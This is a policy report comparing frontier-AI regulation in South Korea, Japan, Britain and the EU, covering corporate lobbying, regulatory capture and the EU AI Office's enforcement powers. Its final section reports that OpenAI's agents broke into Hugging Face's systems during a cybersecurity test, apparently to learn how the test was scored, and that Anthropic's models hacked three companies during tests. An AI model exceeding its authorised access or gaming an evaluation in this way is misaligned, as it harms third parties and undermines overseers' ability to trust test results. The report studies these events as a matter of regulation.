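South Korea's National Assembly merged nineteen bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. It promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it, and most of its duties concern "high-impact" uses, such as hiring and medical care, or the labelling of AI-generated content. One article requires developers of the most capable models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

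The Assembly left the choice of which models the duty covers to a presidential decree. The decree uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the duty applies to very few developers, probably none of them Korean. Large foreign companies must therefore appoint a representative in South Korea, so that the ministry has someone to deal with.

Companies therefore had more than a year's notice of the act but very little notice of its details. The ministry opened the formal comment period on the decree in November 2025 and closed it on 22 December, a month before the duties began.

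The ministry then suspended fines for at least the first year, and normally investigations too, except after serious events such as a death. Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of answering questions. By late September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported that a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee was still complaining in November that it was unclear which companies had which duties, and that the act said too little about who pays when an AI agent causes an accident.

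The grace period ends in January 2027. The Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, has asked the government to extend it because some detailed criteria are still unsettled, the Electronic Times reported on 8 December. An extension would be fair to small companies that cannot tell whether their recruitment software counts as high-impact, but the unsettled criteria are a poor reason to delay the duty on frontier models, which affects a handful of rich companies that already have to publish safety frameworks in California.

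The sanction is small even without a grace period. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a developer that neglects the safety duty can be fined only if it disobeys an order to fix the problem. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be 0.004% of that revenue. The order matters more than the fine, because the ministry can tell a company to suspend what it is doing.

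Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has recommended Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. AWS has an obvious interest in light enforcement, though guidance may well be the sensible priority while so many companies are unsure what the AI Basic Act means. In August the Korean government announced national AI ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines, but left the checklists for each sector until later. Experts quoted by Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, thought the principles were closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules.

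### Japan relied on persuasion and is now adding penalties

Japan's cabinet submitted its AI Promotion Act to parliament on 28 February 2025. Parliament passed it three months later, and it took full effect on 1 September. The act asks businesses to cooperate with government policy but provides no penalty for those that refuse. The government can investigate a case in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give the company guidance or advice and publish what it finds.

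A government request can still influence a company. In October 2025 the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to stop its video model Sora 2 from infringing the copyright of Japanese works, after users had widely shared imitations of anime characters. Japan's digital minister suggested that the government could use the new act if OpenAI did not respond. OpenAI had already promised copyright holders more control, and film studios elsewhere were also complaining, so Japan's request was at most one reason for the change. The case suggests that persuasion works best when a company wants customers in the country and the harm is already public. A developer deciding privately how carefully to test whether a model can help with pathogens faces much less of this pressure.

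Japan's government continued to rely on cooperation through the summer of 2026. In June, prompted partly by Anthropic's Mythos, it drafted a revision of its AI Basic Plan, six months after the first version. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government promised in the draft to work more closely with developers and foreign agencies on misuse, and that it would take public comments before the cabinet approved the plan. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reports that later draft guidelines on intellectual property urge developers to disclose how they collect training data, but are not legally binding.

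By November the government had changed its mind. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports that a Cabinet Office working group presented a draft on 11 November that would require developers of AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the state. Officials could make recommendations, then issue orders backed by penalties. A week later the group narrowed the target to high-performance AI that criminals could use for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. 日本時事新聞 adds that the penalties would apply only to those who fail to report or who disobey an order, and that the rules would cover overseas companies.

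On 27 November the government confirmed that it would amend the act (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). According to Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026), the proposed maximum penalties are a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and a year in prison for individuals, and the amendment would also allow inspections of a company's premises. The rules would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

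The working group's first draft and the government's announcement were only sixteen days apart. Having a statute to amend and fourteen months of experience with a purely advisory law probably helped. But parliament has yet to pass the amendment, and officials will then have to specify what level of performance counts and which safety measures are adequate, which took the EU most of a year.

### The United Kingdom built the tester before the law

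In July 2024 Britain's Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on the most powerful AI models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). In 2025 ministers put the bill off for at least a year. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's programme for the new session of Parliament, did not include an AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026).

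In the meantime, the United Kingdom has built up a strong technical body, the AI Security Institute. Founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, it has more than a hundred technical staff and tests models before release with their developers' consent. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government.

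The arrangement's reliance on consent is also its weakness. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, hear about an incident, or get any response if it disagrees with the company about the danger. The committee identified ten gaps in British law, including no power to demand access to a model or stop its release, no mandatory incident reporting, and inadequate protection for whistleblowers. It recommended filling these gaps and suggested that Britain may also need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

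British ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, cites a lawyer at CMS who thought this overstated. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on copies of their material without a licence, but the law does not ban training itself. Nor does copyright law stop a company from training a dangerous model in California and selling it in London. Days after Narayan's remark, the Cabinet Office quoted him as promising instead to "legislate wherever necessary".

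Over 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

Burnham warned on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. The same day, he had the institute publish a letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Yet *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists no frontier AI bill among his responses. He asked companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with evaluation, and proposed an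 international "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and the government is considering whether that regime could also cover AI incidents and near misses.

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, made the clearest argument against a British law. He told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*). The worry about access has some basis, because Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU in 2024 over regulatory uncertainty, and Britain is a much smaller market. The risk depends on what the law requires, though. A company is unlikely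 to leave Britain over a duty to report incidents when California, New York and the EU already require it to report them, but a long wait for approval might lead it to launch elsewhere first. Avoiding legislation doesn't secure access either. The US directive of June 2026 cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models, even though Britain had no such law.

### Comparing speed, sanctions and consultation

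The table shows the time in each country from the first formal public step to the first duty on AI developers that an authority could enforce. Japan and Britain have no such duty yet, so their times run to 5 December 2026. South Korea's time is an upper limit because it is measured from the first sitting of the Assembly that passed the act.

| | First formal step | First binding duty | Days | Strongest sanction | Public consultation |
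|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Draft measures, 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 126 | Suspension of the service, with fines under other laws | One month on the draft |
| South Korea | Assembly opens, 30 May 2024 | 22 January 2026 | At most 602 | Order to suspend; fine of up to 30 million won, on hold until January 2027 | About 40 days on the decree |
| Japan | Bill submitted, 28 February 2025 | None yet | 645 so far | None yet; 100 million yen and prison proposed | Comments on the AI Basic Plan |
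| United Kingdom | Promise of legislation, 17 July 2024 | None yet | 871 so far | None | No government bill to comment on; MPs took evidence |

China made its rules fastest and has the strongest sanction, since it can keep a service off the market. Its consultation was the least transparent. The regulator did not publish the comments it received, so outsiders cannot see who persuaded it to soften the text. Britain's committee published its evidence but can only make recommendations. Openness does not necessarily cause delay. California held public hearings and votes on SB 53 and finished within a year. The Korean government was slower than California, even though it took less public comment on its decree than the EU took on its code.

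The starting dates also make some countries look faster than they were. China had already required companies to register recommendation algorithms in 2022, and it reused that system for chatbots. Nobody outside the agencies knows how long they worked on the 2023 draft before publishing it. South Korean legislators had let earlier AI bills lapse with the previous Assembly, and a count that starts in 2024 leaves those bills out.

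More importantly, the duties differ. China took 126 days to require checks on what chatbots say, while the EU took much longer to require tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the count included only duties aimed at catastrophic risk, China would have no finishing date, and South Korea would come first among the four countries, with a duty it has not yet enforced.

The dates also do not show whether a rule changes what developers do. The MPs' committee notes that most of the advanced models are made by companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. South Korea and Japan have the same problem, and can mainly threaten a foreign developer's local business. Japan's proposed inspectors could enter an office in Tokyo, but the people and computers that determine whether a model is safe would usually be in California or Hangzhou.

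## What companies gain and contribute when they are consulted

A government has to ask AI developers for much of the information a rule depends on, whether it is writing a statute, a decree or a code. Developers can use that position to make the rule workable or to weaken it, and outsiders often can't tell which they are doing.

### Why regulators need the companies

Developers have the models, most of the test results and most of the records of what has gone wrong, and they employ most of the specialists. Suppose a regulator wants them to test every new version of a model for dangerous abilities. The regulator needs to know how many versions a company trains in a month, how long the tests take, and which changes could plausibly make a model more dangerous. If it guesses, the rule might require hundreds of pointless tests or exempt an update that makes a model more dangerous.

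*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

Independent specialists can supply some of the same knowledge, but many of them depend on industry too. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that university researchers often rely on companies for the computing power to study large models. One researcher interviewed for the paper had asked a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever had ties to the AI company DeepMind, and a large share had.

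Wei and colleagues therefore consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable. But each company decides what to share. Their interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies pick out flattering examples of responsible use. A company may accurately explain to a regulator why a proposed test is impractical while withholding the results of tests it has already run.

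### What companies want from the rules

Companies most often ask for lighter duties. In early 2025 Meta told officials that the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice was "regulatory overreach", according to a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Companies also want to protect their secrets. Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said the first draft raised serious concerns about information security and intellectual property. This concern is partly justified, since a detailed report on how a safeguard fails would help attackers as well as regulators. But a company can use the same argument to hide a result that is merely embarrassing.

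Companies also often ask for uniform rules, which in the United States have become part of the fight over preemption. Some companies also try to shift duties onto others. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies pushing for rules on particular uses of AI, which fall mainly on the businesses that deploy a model, instead of rules on the model itself.

Companies sometimes want strict rules because the rules burden their rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation, such as licensing, to keep new competitors out. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed this motive in AI. One, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered because training a model could cost a billion dollars, which already keeps most newcomers out. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require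 what they already do, so that their competitors have to spend as much.

California's SB 53 partly fits that description because it requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, as the leading ones already did. But a legislator who worried only about the most careless developers would want the same requirement. In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of using fear to capture regulators. The act's main duties apply only to large developers, so it gives Anthropic little protection from startups. Wei and colleagues caution that companies and investors often accuse others of capture when it suits their interests.

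### When influence becomes capture

Wei and colleagues call a policy captured only if industry influence helped to produce it and it harms the public interest, so a good rule that companies lobbied for is not capture. Both conditions are hard to prove. Their interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a policy harmed the public.

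California's legislators, for example, removed an audit requirement from SB 53. To show that this was capture, a critic would have to show that audits would have made the public safer despite the shortage of qualified auditors, and that legislators removed the requirement because companies objected. Industry opposition is well documented, but its effect on the legislators is not.

An official who hears mainly from developers may come to see the problem as they do. Capture of this kind does not require bribery or bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, accepts that the process "need not be a corrupt one".

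*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to regulatory capture. It says the risk is greatest in industries like AI, where change is fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. A rushed legislature has less time to check what companies tell it, but a slow process gives well-funded companies more time to lobby, so delay does little to prevent capture.

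### How companies exert influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States, and promised them anonymity. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The table shows how many experts mentioned each channel of influence.

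| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, meet officials and comment on proposals | 13 |
| Academic influence | Companies fund research or promote researchers who share their views | 10 |
| Control of information | Companies withhold or select what officials see | 9 |
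| Status | Officials defer to industry experts or want to be close to famous executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies stall a committee or legal process | 1 |

Companies often try to set the agenda before anyone drafts a rule. Some interviewees said companies told policymakers that regulation would let China win an AI race, or presented their own safety policies as the natural model for a law. Others said companies like to argue over technical details, where they have the best data and civil society groups struggle to keep up.

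Experts disagreed about the importance of hiring, which lets companies gain contacts as well as expertise. One pointed out that a top aide to Chuck Schumer had become a Microsoft executive, and that Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This may have been a coincidence, but it shows why people worry about such hires. Governments hire from industry too. In September 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs Siemens' supervisory board, as its AI envoy, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). Campaign groups had complained to the Commission about his possible conflicts of interest.

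The interview counts show which channels experts noticed, but not which ones changed policy. The interviewer also gave people a list of channels to consider, which probably made some answers more common. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy, though many were concerned about how much influence they had.

The study also predates the first US frontier laws, and part of it soon became outdated. It lists a weak federal policy that overrides state laws as a possible result of capture, but none of its interviewees thought companies were seeking structural changes like this at the time. A little over a year later, the House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation that parts of the industry had lobbied for.

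### What newer studies add

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most common.

This strongly suggests that the claims are widespread in coverage of AI policy, but it is weak evidence that they influenced policy. An executive who complains about red tape has tried to influence policy, but under Wei and colleagues' stricter definition, that counts as capture only if a harmful policy follows.

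Tran and colleagues tested the more specific theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than every other kind of organisation. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but the difference from other groups was not statistically reliable. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may be leaving the more formal arguments to them.

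The finding counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm officials with research. It is weaker evidence about companies' influence as a whole, because citation counts miss unpublished evidence. For example, if a developer told an agency how often users had broken through its safeguards, that could be the most useful evidence the agency received, even without a citation. Companies can also present such evidence in private meetings, which the study did not cover.

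### Lobbying and campaign money

Industry pays for most of the lobbying on AI. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In the same year, senior European Commission officials registered 77% of their meetings on AI as being with industry. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were each spending about $3 million a year on federal lobbying, and Meta was spending about $26 million on all subjects.

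Election spending has grown much faster. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promised to support candidates who opposed what it considered misguided technology regulation. Two years later the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a single, light national framework for AI. The fund said it had raised $125 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly.

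Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These sums predate most of the midterm campaign, so they understate what both sides eventually spent. The gap between the two sides was still large, and even the campaign for stricter rules relies partly on a company that those rules would bind.

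By December 2026, all three main frontier bills in Congress left stronger state laws in place, which was not what Leading the Future had campaigned for. But a fund of its size can influence legislators without winning many elections, because a state senator who has watched it attack Bores may decide not to sponsor the next bill.

### The dispute over access to the European code

The best-documented dispute over access is about the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their report on it in April 2025, after the third draft, drawing on interviews with insiders and on companies' lobbying papers.

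Their first complaint was about the separate workshops for model providers. Fifteen American companies, nearly half of those on the list, received invitations. About 350 other organisations had to rely on larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the AI Office should answer. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* adds that only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting. The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops, but sources told the campaigners that it did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were possible.

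The European Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said everyone taking part had used the same channels and had an equal chance to contribute, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers attended dedicated workshops as well as the plenary sessions open to everyone.

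The Commission could have made a better defence by pointing out that the AI Act itself gives providers the leading role in drawing up the code, with other groups in support, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the number of participants, but most of the others never got a private session with the chairs.

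The second complaint was that companies used this access to weaken the text. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. That draft also replaced a duty to run copyright checks on other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

The order of events fits the campaigners' account, but the chairs might have decided for themselves that discrimination did not qualify as a systemic risk, since the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities. Several legislators who had negotiated the Act rejected that reading in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), telling the responsible commissioner that making it voluntary to address such risks "was never the intention". Brando Benifei, the first to sign, told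 Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have played a part, as the Trump administration was hostile to European technology rules. If it did, the companies had help from the US government, which had more leverage than they did.

The campaigners also questioned the contractors that supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and summarised written comments. Summarising hundreds of submissions is an influential job, but nobody has shown that the contractors slanted their summaries.

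In June 2025 Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They argued that some officials had come to measure the code's success by how many big companies signed it, so a company could win concessions by threatening not to sign.

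They published no documents to support the claim about exclusive access, though MediaLaws confirms that the Commission consulted providers between the third draft and the final text. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat the concern, but their work is not independent confirmation because they cite this article and Oueslati is one of them. *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) reports that an AI Office official had said in May that American companies were "very proactive" and had not changed their attitude since Trump took office.

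On the day the final code came out, CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, said it still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead the European Parliament's monitoring of the Act, accepted the code as a compromise that "retains core protections" despite intense lobbying, according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025).

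There is strong evidence that access was unequal. The evidence that access changed the text is fairly good for discrimination and copyright but weaker for safety, since the final code kept outside evaluation and manipulation testing despite industry objections. Companies' threat not to sign may matter more when the AI Office next updates the code. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could make a code official without the companies' signatures by giving it general validity, but the EU has since removed that power.

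### What European experts thought of self-regulation

Before the drafting began, many European specialists already opposed relying on industry. In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues asked experts whether EU policy should "continue to rely on industry self-regulation" through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. On a five-point scale, 35% strongly disagreed, 45% disagreed, 10% were neutral and 10% agreed.

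The researchers invited 203 people but report only 19 responses to the round that included this question, just one of them from industry. The percentages fit 20 answers rather than 19, so 16 people probably disagreed. The wording also describes codes and standards as self-regulation, although under the AI Act they explain duties that a regulator can enforce.

In the same round, 55% of the experts rated standard-setting with industry as somewhat or very important for keeping regulation up to date. Many of them therefore seem to accept industry's help writing the details, as long as the system does not depend on that help.

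### Whether negotiating a rule saves time

One argument for drafting rules with companies is that early agreement prevents later delay. The United States has tested this through negotiated rulemaking. An agency brings together companies, public interest groups and others the rule would affect, and they try to agree on a text before the agency formally proposes it. Supporters expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

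The legal scholar Cary Coglianese checked both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). Twelve rules that the EPA had negotiated took an average of 2.8 years, about ten weeks less than the 3.0-year average for its ordinary rules. Opponents challenged six of the twelve in court, compared with about a quarter of EPA rules in general. Agencies tend to negotiate when agreement looks likely, so the comparison should have favoured negotiation.

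Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the procedure, disputed the results in 2000. He argued that Coglianese had blamed negotiation for delays that had other causes and had counted minor legal filings as serious challenges. He calculated that negotiation cut the time by about a third. With only twelve rules, the choice of which delays to count can change the answer. But a government choosing a procedure cannot know which talks will fail, so it should include failed talks when estimating how long negotiation takes.

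Consultation slowed the European code even though the code did not need the companies' agreement. The wait for each new text grew from 35 days to 82 and then to 121. MediaLaws writes that drafting paused after criticism of the third draft, and the AI Office official told Kroet that the Commission had missed its deadline because participants asked for more time. The code still took far less time than the EU's AI standards, so consultation seems to be faster when the people consulted cannot block the result.

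### Safeguards against capture

Publishing comments and meeting records is the easiest safeguard. US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule and usually post them online, which let Tran and colleagues compare them. If the AI Office had published Google's and Microsoft's papers when they arrived, anyone could have noticed the identical wording while there was still time to respond. Even with publication, businesses have disproportionate influence on final US rules, according to research by Susan Webb Yackee and others that Tran and colleagues cite. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees also doubted that transparency alone would be enough.

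A second safeguard is to fund a group to represent the public. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite accepted that regulators benefit from cooperating with companies, but warned that cooperation makes it easier for companies to capture them. They proposed giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations, and the same power to take a company to court. The group could then object if a regulator conceded too much.

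Their case was mainly theoretical, and companies could try to capture the third party too. But the problem they described did arise in Brussels, where civil society groups often had one or two people to follow the whole code. EU grants have helped the consumer group ANEC put experts in every working group of the AI standards committee. This shows that funding can help groups attend, but not yet that their attendance changes the text. Groups without some influence may leave. Eunews reports that Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the code after the third draft, complaining, "We have not been heard".

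The EU also had independent chairs draft its code. This probably helped, since the chairs kept a general requirement for outside evaluation that companies had asked them to make optional. But independent drafters can't remove the pressure on the officials above them. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the big companies refused to sign.

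Drafters can also publish a reason for each important change. The chairs did this when they limited outside evaluation in their second draft, so critics could see which objections had persuaded the chairs. Reasons are less informative when officials write them mainly for a court. Love studied 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023 (cited in Tran and colleagues) and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments involved no change to the binding text. Love concluded that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves legally.

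The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that a member of the European Parliament asked whether the code requires less than the AI Act does, and that the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more clarity. One possible gap concerns energy consumption, according to the Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. A short published explanation of how each part of the code meets the Act would have let readers check whether the code falls short.

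None of these measures gives a regulator its own knowledge of the models. Wei and colleagues put most weight on building technical expertise in government and civil society, and on reporting duties that let officials verify what companies tell them. Hiring people who have run such tests at a developer would help, so a strict ban on moving between industry and government could leave a regulator more dependent on the companies. Limiting what officials can do after they leave, and paying them better while they stay, would address the conflict of interest with less loss of expertise.

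## How the rules are enforced, and by whom

The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine frontier developers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company's computers. The break-in became the first practical test of the AI Act. It also led California to take OpenAI to court in November.

### An EU case from first question to fine

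An EU case normally begins informally, with a technical compliance dialogue in which AI Office staff discuss safety practices with a company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the office's "first tool of choice". If talking is not enough, the Commission can take up to five formal steps, and the case can end at any point.

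1. **Information request.** The Commission asks for documents and answers. If a company ignores the request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. A false, incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine.
2. **Model evaluation.** The Commission tests the model itself or appoints an independent expert to do it.
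3. **Order to reduce the risk.** The Commission tells the company to fix the problem. It usually holds a structured dialogue first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains.
4. **Restriction or recall.** The Commission limits the model's availability in the EU, or has the company withdraw or recall it.
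5. **Fine.** The Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to respond and can ask to see the evidence before the Commission decides.

In the second step, the Commission can get much more access than voluntary evaluators usually do. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand a model's weights and source code, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, and more. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, presumably so that the company cannot learn the tests and train a model to pass them.

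If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding, before it opens proceedings. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, so a company could pay for mistakes it made with a model it has since retired.

Suppose a company with a worldwide annual turnover of €2 billion releases a model without assessing whether it could carry out cyberattacks. Its maximum fine in the EU would be €60 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is more than €15 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. In California, the maximum for a company of this size is $1 million per violation.

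The €60 million is the maximum fine. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A recall might cost the company more. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue from selling the model in Europe, a year off the market would cost it €400 million in revenue.

### What the AI Office has done since August

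The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The date of 29 August given in some accounts is too late. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview Euractiv published on 26 August that the Commission had already used its new powers that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported, also on 26 August, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

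Most of the requests concerned copyright and went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission also sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

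Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. This approach rewards cooperation and saves a small office from asking for documents it already has. But a company that has a serious incident can also avoid a formal request for some time by talking to officials informally, and the public cannot see what those officials ask for.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the office had also opened channels for complaints about AI systems, for reports by companies that build on someone else's model, and for whistleblowers. The chairs of the Code of Practice had urged it to create the whistleblower channel. The office gets most of its information from the companies, so an employee who can report in confidence may be its best check on the companies'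 answers.

Few people are available to follow up. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two figures may come from different dates or count different people, but the difference hardly matters. The code's chairs expected five to fifteen companies to have systemic-risk duties, so 36 people would be about two to seven per company, even if they did no other work.

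A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends that the EU AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. They can advise on how to test a model but do not replace full-time investigators.

Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders, in an open letter, to use all the Commission's powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing use and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

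### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the AI Act

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack while taking a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.

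| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic says its models hacked into three companies during tests |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first information requests |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says the EU could recall models |
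| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Euronews reports formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
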